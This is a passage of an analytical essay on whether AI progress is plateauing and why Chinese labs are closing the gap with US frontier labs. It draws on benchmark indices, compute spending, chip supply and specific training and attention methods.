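E = k × C^(−α)

E is the error that further training can still remove, C is compute, and k and α are constants. If halving the error takes about ninety times the compute, as Fogelson and colleagues calculated, α is about 0.15. Starting from an error of 100, tenfold increases in compute have these effects:

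| Compute | Error | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 71 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 15 |

Going from 100 to 1,000 units of compute takes a hundred times as much extra compute as going from 1 to 10, and removes half as much error. Each extra unit therefore removes about 1/200 as much error. By this measure, those who say progress has plateaued are right.

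That conclusion does not follow, because compute has also been growing exponentially, and a constant percentage fall in error can add more and more to the length of task a model can complete. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, each with the same chance ε of going wrong, and one mistake ruins the result. The chance of completing n steps is (1 − ε)^n, which equals 50% when n is about 0.69/ε. A model that fails on 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps, and one that fails on 0.5% has the same chance of completing 138. Halving the error doubles the task length, so constant percentage reductions in error produce exponential growth in task length.

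Pretraining at this rate would still be too slow to explain METR's results. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, the error halves about every twenty months, and this simple model predicts that task length doubles in the same time. METR's doubling times are four to seven months. Other improvements must account for the difference, such as reinforcement learning that teaches models to notice and repair mistakes.

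In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much progress comes from outside pretraining by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their ECI scores still rose over time, 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (interval 35% to 75%). By that estimate, a complete halt in pretraining progress would cut the pace of improvement roughly in half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

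### Saturated tests and checkable answers

Ceiling effects can also make progress at the frontier look slower than it is. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, MMLU scores rose by less than 4 points, while ECI scores rose by 11.

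The objection that gains are narrow is harder to answer. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that clearly show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Both subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers, and labs have deliberately targeted them. Much of METR's evidence about Anthropic also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Models do worse on messier work. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Mantell and Stewart report that results on EBR-bench, a test built around a complex board game, suggest that models struggle to learn from experience. However, METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, though the length of task that models could complete differed.

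This evidence shows that the acceleration is limited in scope, but not that progress has slowed. Showing a slowdown would require a measure on which the pace has fallen. The US–China gap has narrowed mainly on programming and office tasks, close to where the US speed-up is best documented, so a plateau in an area such as literary judgement could not have caused the narrowing.

### Slower, costlier or harder to see

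People who talk about a plateau may mean that progress has slowed, that each gain costs more, or that ordinary users notice the gains less. The evidence is against a general slowdown. There is fairly good evidence that each gain costs more, and there are simple reasons to expect users to notice the gains less.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic, estimates how much extra labour the faster pace requires. Cotra treats capability as training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its old rate, doubling the overall pace requires savings to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding those savings takes both labour and experimental compute. If the two matter equally and experimental compute is fixed, labour must rise by the square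 of the speedup in savings. Cotra uses a speedup of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty, and so estimates that four to nine times as much labour is needed.

A faster pace also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models help them about twelvefold. If these rough figures are right, easy gains are running out, much as in the plateau explanation, but AI systems are doing enough of the extra work to keep progress going.

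Labs can also improve results by letting a model run for longer on each task, which could make recent gains too expensive to sustain. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. The discussion there proposes checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks is doubling faster than the models' time horizon.

How much progress a user notices depends on the length of their tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, that increase raises its chance of completing a ten-minute task from 95% to 99%, and a four-hour task from 30% to 79%. Someone who asks for help with emails would hardly notice the change, but it would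 make a large difference to someone who delegates half a day of programming.

Users of the faster versions may see even less progress. Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Instant, from May 2026, at 143.6, only a point above o1, from December 2024, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7.

### Slow stretches and the narrowing gap

The US frontier has not slowed overall, but it has had slow stretches, and some of the narrowing happened during them. The table uses Epoch AI's scores every six months, plus the date of the last models in the September data. The lag is the time since a US model first scored at least as high as the best Chinese one.

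| Date | Best US score | Best Chinese score | Point gap | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 126.2 | 117.0 | 9.2 | 9.6 months |
| 1 July 2024 | 130.0 | 125.3 | 4.7 | 15.6 months |
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 133.1 | 9.6 | 3.6 months |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 142.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 months |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 146.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 months |
| 1 July 2026 | 162.5 | 153.6 | 8.9 | 6.6 months |
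| 13 August 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 5.3 months |

The US record rose by less than 4 points in the first half of 2024 and by less than 5 in the first half of 2025. In both periods, the point gap shrank by more than 4 points but the lag did not shrink, which fits a plateau. But each time, new US models reopened most or all of the gap within six months.

In 2026, by contrast, the lag fell from 8.5 months in January to 5.3 in August, even though the US record rose by more than 7 points in the first half of the year, in line with its usual pace. In the last six weeks, Kimi K3 raised the Chinese record by almost 4 points while no US model set a new one. If the US had kept gaining 14 points a year in those weeks, the gap would still have shrunk from 8.9 points to about 7. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points, so the exact lags matter less than the direction of the change.

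The narrowing on Artificial Analysis's tests fits a plateau even less well. The lag fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of that fall seems to have come after October 2025, judging by the faster Chinese gains that scaling01 measured from around then. In that later period, the US frontier was rising faster on the ECI than its two-year average, and Anthropic was improving its models faster than before.

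## Earlier catch-ups and other trailing labs

Open-weight models have caught up with the leading closed ones before, and each time a new method put US labs ahead again. Each catch-up may have been faster than the last, but that depends heavily on which models one compares. If easy gains had run out, trailing labs outside China should also have been closing in on the frontier. In 2026, some of them were, but not all.

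### Three eras of language models

Cloutier and colleagues argue that no single set of tests can measure every model since 2022. People write tests to separate the models of their day, and labs then improve on those tests until the scores no longer say much. The study therefore gives each era its own tests:

- **Early scaling (2022–2024):** school mathematics, short programming problems, trivia and multiple-choice questions.
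- **Reasoning (2024–2025):** harder tests, including competition mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of obscure expert-level questions.
- **Agentic (from 2025):** software engineering, command-line work, web research and banking tasks.

Cloutier and colleagues chose the leading models based on what they saw as expert consensus, and the tests based on "personal taste and popularity". They kept Humanity's Last Exam despite its known faults because it had no close substitute. They ran most of the tests themselves, using software and hardware from the time of each open model's release.

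To combine the tests, they compared each model with the best result of its era:

composite = 100 × average of (model's score / best score in the era)

The first era opened with a gap of 35.8 points on the composite score between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (75.7) and Meta's Llama 2 (39.9). The second era opened with a gap of only 12.1 points between OpenAI's first reasoning model and DeepSeek-R1.

A point represents a different raw-score gap in each era because it is relative to the best model's score. If the best model scores 90% on a test, a model 9 percentage points behind loses 10 points. If the best model scores 30%, a model 9 percentage points behind loses 30 points. Some of the difference between 35.8 and 12.1 may therefore come from the tests.

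Closing times depend less on this scaling, because dividing every score on a test by the same number does not change which model did better on that test. It does change how much each test counts in the average, though, and the third era is not over, so a new record on one test could still change the date at which an open model is counted as having caught up.

### Does the closing time halve?

The closing time is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. Cloutier and colleagues give closing times of 8.5 months for the second era and 4.8 and 6 months for two pairs of models in the third. The first-era times in the table are calculated from the models' release dates. The last column shows each closing time divided by the leading labs' average interval between releases, which was 213 days in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the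 third.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Closing time | Leaders' releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | About 17 months | 2.4 |
| Early scaling | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | About 7.5 months | 1.1 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 4.8 months | 2.9 |
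| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 6 months | 3.6 |

The claim that the time taken to close the gap halves in each era comes from the sequence 17, 8.5 and 4.8 months. If the model to match in the third era is GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, the second drop is only about 30%. If the model to match in the first era is GPT-4o, the first drop disappears, although DeepSeek V3 was still slightly behind GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5.

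The 17-month figure is also doubtful. Epoch AI's index rates DeepSeek-V2, an open model from May 2024, as equal to GPT-4, which was stronger than GPT-3.5 Turbo. By that measure, an open model had passed GPT-3.5 Turbo at least two months before Llama 3.1 came out.

The second era's closing time depends on which tests are used. On the Progress Index, which Raschka uses to measure each model's lag, the original R1 matched a model released 130 days earlier, and o1-preview came out exactly 130 days before R1. That gives a closing time of 4.3 months, which is half of what Cloutier and colleagues found and shorter than either of their third-era figures.

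Other observers see a fairly steady lag. Open-weight models have trailed by roughly three to nine months since mid-2023, according to an Artificial Analysis talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*. In February 2026 Lambert put the gap at about six months and "holding steady", and thought it would most likely be six to nine months in the future. But that was before Moonshot released K2.6 and K3.

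The leaders released models four times as often in the third era as in the first, so followers matched a given model in fewer months but fell more releases behind in that time. A follower could match the first model of an era and still trail the frontier. When GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 in June 2026, Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, which was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2 on Artificial Analysis's index.

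### New methods and imitation

Cloutier and colleagues explain the pattern as a cycle in which a leading lab moves ahead with a new method and other labs copy it, sometimes aided by distillation, until another method starts the next era.

If each era's easy gains run out but the next era brings new ones, the US frontier should slow late in each era and speed up when the next one begins. Epoch AI's index roughly fits this pattern. Progress was slow in early 2024, shortly before the reasoning era began, and for most of 2025, shortly before the agentic era.

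A slow stretch does not necessarily mean that a method was exhausted, however. Cloutier and colleagues say OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter, while it worked on reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining progress may have stalled because the gains had run out or because the company had stopped pursuing them.

Choosing the eras in hindsight also makes cycles easy to find. An analyst who starts a new era whenever the leaders jump ahead will always find that gaps open at the start of an era and shrink later. Cloutier and colleagues relied partly on judgement to date the start of the agentic era. They chose Opus 4.5 because experts considered it reliable, although GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship at the time, did better on their tests.

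Imitation could produce the cycle even if easy gains haven't run out and the leader keeps improving. The agentic era looks more like imitation than a plateau, since Moonshot matched Opus 4.5 in less than five months even though the leaders were releasing a model every 51 days. Under either explanation, near-parity late in an era would be a poor predictor of the gap after the next new method.

### Where developers improve most

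Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, examined whether AI developers in general catch up with the leaders. They used ratings from Arena, a site where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026, across eight categories of request, including coding, mathematics and creative writing.

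Whenever a developer's top-rated model changed, they measured how much its rating rose in each category. They then compared that gain with how far the old model had been behind its best rival:

Δθ = η + γ + β × g + ε

Here Δθ is the gain in rating and g is the earlier gap. The term η is a constant for each developer in each category, which accounts for differences such as one lab always improving quickly at coding. The term γ is a constant for each category in each quarter, which accounts for shared changes such as every lab getting better at mathematics in the same period. The term ε is the unexplained remainder.

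The estimate of β was 0.48 (standard error 0.12), so a gap 10 points larger went with a gain 4.8 points larger. The estimate comes from 106 releases by 12 developers, and the relationship was positive for ten of the developers. It was stronger in 2026 (0.85) than in 2025 (0.46).

Noise could produce a similar result. If an old model's rating is too low by chance, both its gap and its successor's gain will look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, and their estimate barely changed. They also split 116,257 individual comparisons into random halves and found that noise alone would give a β of about 0.10.

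The regression shows which subjects developers improve in, so it can't establish whether Chinese labs are gaining on US ones. A lab that always worked on its weakest subject first would produce a positive β even if it never got closer to the leader overall.

A separate measurement does show models bunching together. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the first and tenth models fell by 53%, and the gap between the first and fiftieth fell by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind another should still win about 36% of votes against it. A plateau would produce this pattern, but so would voters who mostly ask for things that all good models can now do.

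Some developers' models kept the same strengths and weaknesses throughout, such as Cohere's advantage in creative writing. This is evidence against the strongest form of Marcus's claim that everyone's models are becoming alike.

### Diminishing returns as a possible cause

Raman and colleagues also prove that diminishing returns can make developers converge. In a simplified example, a follower closes half the gap with each release, and the leader gains 10 points between releases. The gap before each release settles at 20 points, because the release cuts it to 10 and the leader then adds 10 more. If the leader's gains shrink toward zero, the gap does too.

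The general result requires that further investment bring every developer smaller and smaller gains, and that improvements continue to go where the gaps are. The Arena data support the second condition but do not establish the first, and evidence from other measures indicates that the US frontier has kept its pace. Raman and colleagues call diminishing returns a plausible mechanism but say their analysis "cannot identify the underlying mechanism".

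A large gap can mean that the developer's old model was weak or that its rival was strong. Raman and colleagues separated the two and found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better new model (estimated effect −0.08, standard error 0.12). The effect should be positive if developers improved mainly by copying the best rival in each category, as in Gan's model of diffusion. The result is only weak evidence against copying, because the calculation removes anything that all developers learned in the same quarter.

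### Amazon, Mistral, Meta and xAI as a control group

Western labs that trail the leaders can serve as a rough control group. They face no US export controls, so if the gap is narrowing only because development in China is faster, these labs should remain behind.

Amazon and Mistral are further behind than Moonshot. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 on the Progress Index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Amazon's Ergo at 323. By those scores, Moonshot was about three months behind the frontier and Amazon about six.

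Mistral, the leading French developer, released a preview of Large 4 in October and said it significantly outperformed every open-weight model from the US or Europe. Artificial Analysis gave the model 38 points, below open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, as Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*.

That ranking continues an older pattern. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) compares the best open model from each region on Arena and on Artificial Analysis's index. On both, the best Chinese model passed the best US one in late 2024 and was still ahead in January 2026.

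However, comparing only open models leaves out important US followers such as Meta and SpaceXAI (xAI's successor), which now keep their best models closed. Both had models above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, and by mid-September both had models ranked above Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had fallen to ninth place. Moonshot is also the most successful of dozens of Chinese developers, so it is fairer to compare it with the best Western follower than with Amazon or Mistral. By that comparison, Chinese followers had little or no lead in September.

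The labs in this control group have not converged steadily over time. Meta's Llama 3.1 was level with the best closed model on Epoch AI's index in mid-2024, but Llama 4 Maverick was almost seven months behind in April 2025. Meta then recovered in 2026. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* put xAI's Grok 3 close behind the leaders. By August 2026, Grok 4.5 was above 50 on Artificial Analysis' index, according to a chart described by Willison, but the leader was at 63.

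Amazon has improved from a weak start. The journalist Heath reported that an early version of Nova, its previous family of models, ranked 79th on Arena. The Decoder reported that Nova 2.0 Pro gained 30 points on Artificial Analysis's index and came close to the top group.

Meta's decline is hard to explain if all labs were converging because easy gains had run out. Meta fell back during one of the US frontier's slow periods, when catching up should have been easiest, even though it had far more money than DeepSeek.

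### Followers on held-out tests

Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with other models on public tests and on tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of training. The table gives some of the results in percent. AI SWE, one of the held-out sets, covers software engineering. Thinking Machines Lab is a US start-up.

| Model | Developer | AI SWE (held out) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AutomationBench-AA |
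|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Anthropic | 85.3 | 71.3 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 65.4 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 70.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 58.6 | 77.9 | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab | 51.3 | 67.3 | 12.9 | 45.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 44.3 | 69.5 | 36.9 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 39.4 | 59.1 | 30.1 | 57.8 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 28.1 | 56.6 | 5.1 | 49.7 |

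In Amazon's full comparison, K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public tests but lost on all three held-out sets. Amazon had an interest in the held-out result, chose the tasks, and presumably trained Ergo for similar work, even if it kept the tasks themselves out of training. Still, the results show that Ergo's longer lag on the Progress Index may not hold for every kind of work.

The scores also bear on whether public tests overstate the ability of Chinese models in particular. K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but on AI SWE they trailed it by 27 and 20 points respectively. Relative to Opus 5.5, K3.1 Pro did about 33 points worse on AI SWE than on DeepSWE, and Ergo about 23 points worse. DeepSWE seems to overstate the ability of Ergo, the US follower, as well, though by less than it does for the Chinese K3.1 Pro. DeepSWE is one of the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues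 use for the agentic era. They prefer Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although K3 has the higher composite score.

Mistral's scores show a similar pattern. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that 60% of the tests were private or had secret answers. Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026) reports that twelve models with published or promised weights lost 12 to 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. Mistral Large 4 lost 13. AI agents wrote the article and no person checked it before publication, so the figures may be unreliable. If they are right, the revision lowered the score of a trailing European lab's model about as much as those of other open-weight models.

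### Money, goals and talent

Amazon is much richer than Moonshot, so money cannot explain why Moonshot is ahead, but it may explain part of Mistral's lag. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, and 蕃新聞's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) ("Artificial Analysis results are out: Mistral Large 4 preview scores 38") reports that the training took about two months. Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, less than half as many as Kimi K3.

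Extra money may also buy a smaller lead than expected. Lambert is surprised that the greater resources of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not given them a growing lead over open models. He suggests that performance may rise with the logarithm of compute. In that case, spending ten times as much would add the same number of points whatever the starting budget.

The labs also have different goals. Amazon designed Ergo to be fast and cheap. On AI SWE it averaged 14.3 minutes and $1.41 a task, compared with 21.7 minutes and $1.58 for K3.1 Pro. When Nova was doing badly on Arena, Amazon's chief AI scientist, Rohit Prasad, told Heath that the usual tests were "getting noisy" and did not show what models could do. This view was convenient for Amazon, but a company that holds it may put less effort into test scores. Mistral aims Large 4 at governments and companies that want to run a model on their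 own servers.

Amazon and Moonshot also differ in experience. Ergo is the first model from a team Amazon had put together only 11 months earlier, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents*, while Moonshot had already released several generations of Kimi. Amazon's next model will therefore be a fairer comparison than its first. Still, a new team with enough money can evidently get within six months of the frontier in less than a year, which suggests that following has become fairly easy.

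## Compute, methods and release pace in Chinese labs

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the US frontier with roughly a tenth of the compute, which requires efficiency. But efficiency alone doesn't show that faster development is closing the gap, because a lab can be efficient every year without catching up. On Epoch AI's index, the pace of Chinese progress rose in 2026 only because of Kimi K3, which seems to have benefited more from extra compute than from better methods.

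### What the labs spend

Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with MiniMax and Z.ai uses figures from different periods. Anthropic's come from press reports about the whole of 2025, while the Chinese companies' come from stock-market filings that cover the first nine months of the year for MiniMax and the first six for Z.ai. The table, in millions of dollars, scales the Chinese figures up to a full year.

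| Company | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4,100 | 2,700 | 6,800 |
| Z.ai | 366 | 18 | 384 |
| MiniMax | 189 | 51 | 240 |

Anthropic spent 11 times as much in total as the two Chinese companies combined. On research and training, which matter more for capability, it spent about 7 times as much as the two combined and 11 times as much as Z.ai alone. If the Chinese companies' spending rose during the year, the true ratios are somewhat lower.

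The best figures for DeepSeek come from the minutes of an investor meeting, which leaked in July 2026. *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* (Zhang) reports that, according to the minutes, DeepSeek had about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, and Fortune (2026) reported that Bloomberg had not verified the online posts about the meeting. Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, named after a 2022 Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimates that xAI had around 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, over thirty times DeepSeek's figure, and xAI was probably only the fifth-largest US lab by compute.

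US spending is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, growing about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's entire first round of outside funding raised about $7 billion. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, so they cannot easily pay for a similar expansion out of sales. Investors are not making up the difference. Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China.

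The supply of chips limits how long the US labs can keep this up. World AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI also estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding faster than total capacity, so their share of it must be growing. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), this may continue for a few more years, after which continued scaling would require "an economic transformation". Any slowdown at the frontier after that could come from a shortage of chips.

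### Bought, rented, smuggled and home-made chips

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute run from 5% to about an eighth, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and that this share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and includes Chinese-made chips, estimates that China accounts for about 10% of the compute added since 2022 and the US for 72%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also counts smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese companies use over the internet. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), out of a world total of about 20 million.

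Smuggling may account for a third of China's compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics also suggest that the flow is large. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The US has both loosened and tightened its controls on chip sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there, although Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies had to wait months to order it, and then could do so only for certain uses. In May 2026, according to *China's Open-Weight Takeover* by the venture capital firm Wing, the US began requiring a licence for sales to any Chinese-owned buyer, wherever it was based. This closed a route through data centres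 in Singapore and Malaysia, at least for new purchases.

Chinese chips cannot yet fill the gap in compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. The data centre described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 7% of the capacity of the largest US site.

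Using Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's sets Chinese labs back more in training models than in running them. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that one of Nvidia's best chips does the work of three to five Huawei chips when a finished model is answering requests, but eight to ten when a lab is training a model. Training needs more raw calculation, and the chips have to exchange updates constantly.

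Reinforcement learning is mostly the easier kind of work, because the model spends most of the time generating attempts at tasks, much as it generates answers for users. The industry's shift from pretraining toward reinforcement learning may therefore have made China's weaker chips more useful. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek's roughly 16,000 Huawei chips could handle its current users and much of its post-training.

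The food-delivery company Meituan has shown that pretraining on Chinese chips is possible too. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and Cunningham calculates that the final run would have taken about 33 days. However, LongCat performs well below the frontier, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

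### Inventing and copying methods

In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that neither inventing new methods nor copying the leaders' methods would offset a tenfold difference in compute, because richer labs benefit too. It was more optimistic about distillation.

Having little compute gives a small lab some advantage in invention, because a risky idea that fails wastes only a small training run, whereas a US lab would have wasted a huge one. But labs have to test whether an idea still works in large models, and they spend most of their compute on such experiments. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also save proportionally more compute in larger training runs.

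US labs can also pay more for talent. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The US figure is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who join US institutions stay there.

Labs can copy a new method quickly. Several produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Chinese labs also still have to run experiments. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 12% of MiniMax's research compute in 2025, excluding its video models.

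Chinese and US labs also copy from each other. Raschka points out in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that one component of K3 is essentially the same as one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Chinese labs also borrow heavily from one another. Moonshot used DeepSeek's compressed attention memory in K3, then replaced it with a newer DeepSeek method in K3.1 Pro, and Z.ai put Moonshot's attention design into GLM-5.3-Flash. Outsiders can't see how many of these methods the closed US labs have adopted.

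### Three Chinese methods, step by step

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention reduces the memory needed for long texts by compressing what the attention layers store. An attention layer turns each fragment of text, or token, into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares its query with the keys of all earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best. The model therefore has to store the key and value of every earlier token.

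A layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. codepointer, in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, works out the storage for a layer of K3's size, with 96 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value:

ordinary attention: 96 × (128 + 128) = 24,576 numbers per token

DeepSeek's method: 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token

The method saves memory by storing one short summary of each token, which all the heads share, and rebuilding each head's key and value from it when needed. This makes the memory about 42 times smaller. For a text of a million tokens, one layer needs about 1.2 gigabytes instead of 49. The comparison overstates the method's advantage a little, because many other models already shrink this memory in simpler ways.

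Another DeepSeek method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. To learn from an attempt at a task, a lab needs to know whether the attempt was better or worse than expected. The usual method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict the expected score. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average score as the expectation:

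advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the successful answer more likely and the failed ones less likely. The lab no longer has to store or train the second network, but it has to generate several attempts per task. The model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same score. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1.

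Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, the third method, goes further than compressing the attention memory and gives it a fixed size. It weights each earlier value vᵢ by the plain product of the query q and that token's key kᵢ, without the usual step that rescales the weights to add up to 1. The sum can then be rearranged:

output = Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢ vᵢᵀ) = qᵀ S

S is a 128-by-128 table of numbers, and each new token adds to it. The model no longer needs the individual keys and values, so the memory and the work per token stay the same however long the text is.

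The drawback is that all memories share one table and interfere with one another. Moonshot's method reduces the interference in three steps for each token. It first fades each row at its own rate, so that some rows keep information for a whole document and others for only a few tokens. It then removes what the table already returns for the new token's key, and finally writes in the new value.

A fixed table still cannot reliably return an exact word from far back, so K3 uses this design in 69 of its 93 layers and DeepSeek's in the other 24. At a million tokens, the mixture needs about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if every layer used DeepSeek's method. Below about 2,900 tokens, the mixture needs more memory than DeepSeek's method would. In a smaller test model, Zhang (2025) and colleagues at Moonshot measured a 75% reduction in this memory and up to six times the output speed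 at a million tokens.

A small change then made the design run much faster in training. AI chips have special units for multiplying tables of numbers. On an H100, these are about fifteen times as fast as the general-purpose units. In the earlier version, some of the fading calculations could produce numbers too large for the special units' format. Moonshot limited how much a row can fade in one step, which keeps the numbers in range. *Kimi K3*, a set of notes by Diogenes / Oratis, credits this change with a roughly tenfold improvement in how well the model uses the chips.

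These are original advances, but efficient handling of long texts is no longer unique to Chinese labs. Epoch AI measured how long several US models take to start answering as the input grows. For GPT-5.6, the delay grew with the square of the input length, as expected with ordinary attention. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, it grew almost in proportion to the length, so Anthropic has probably found a more efficient method of its own.

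### Where K3's improvement came from

In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, released a year earlier, and credits it to data and training recipes as well as architecture. The gain is respectable but not unusual, given that Gundlach and colleagues assume every developer gets a 3.9-fold gain each year from better algorithms and cheaper hardware.

K3 also used much more compute. A common approximation for pretraining is

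compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are those the model uses for any one token. Bai, Bao and Zu (2025), in *Kimi K2*, give 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. K3 has 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used, but Cunningham assumes 35 trillion, the amount Meituan reported for LongCat. The formula then gives 2.2 × 10²⁵, about seven times as much as K2, and Cunningham's own estimate is slightly higher.

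Seven times the compute and 2.5 times the efficiency give a combined gain of about 18-fold. On a logarithmic scale, used because the two factors multiply, compute contributed about two-thirds of the gain and efficiency one-third. With 20 trillion tokens instead of 35, compute would still have contributed more than half of it.

K3's price is also consistent with its gains having come from size. DeepSeek's R1 had only 37 billion active parameters, and its low cost was a large part of its appeal. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) notes that these prices did not make it a discount substitute for US models.

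We can estimate how much of the tenfold difference in compute Chinese labs make up in practice from how far they lag behind the leader. If the leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year, as in Gundlach and colleagues' model, a lab with the same methods and a tenth of the compute should be about ten and a half months behind (ln 10 / ln 14 years). A shorter lag means the lab is getting more out of its compute, whether by invention, copying or distillation.

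| Time lag | Equivalent compute disadvantage | Part of a tenfold difference made up |
|---|---|---|
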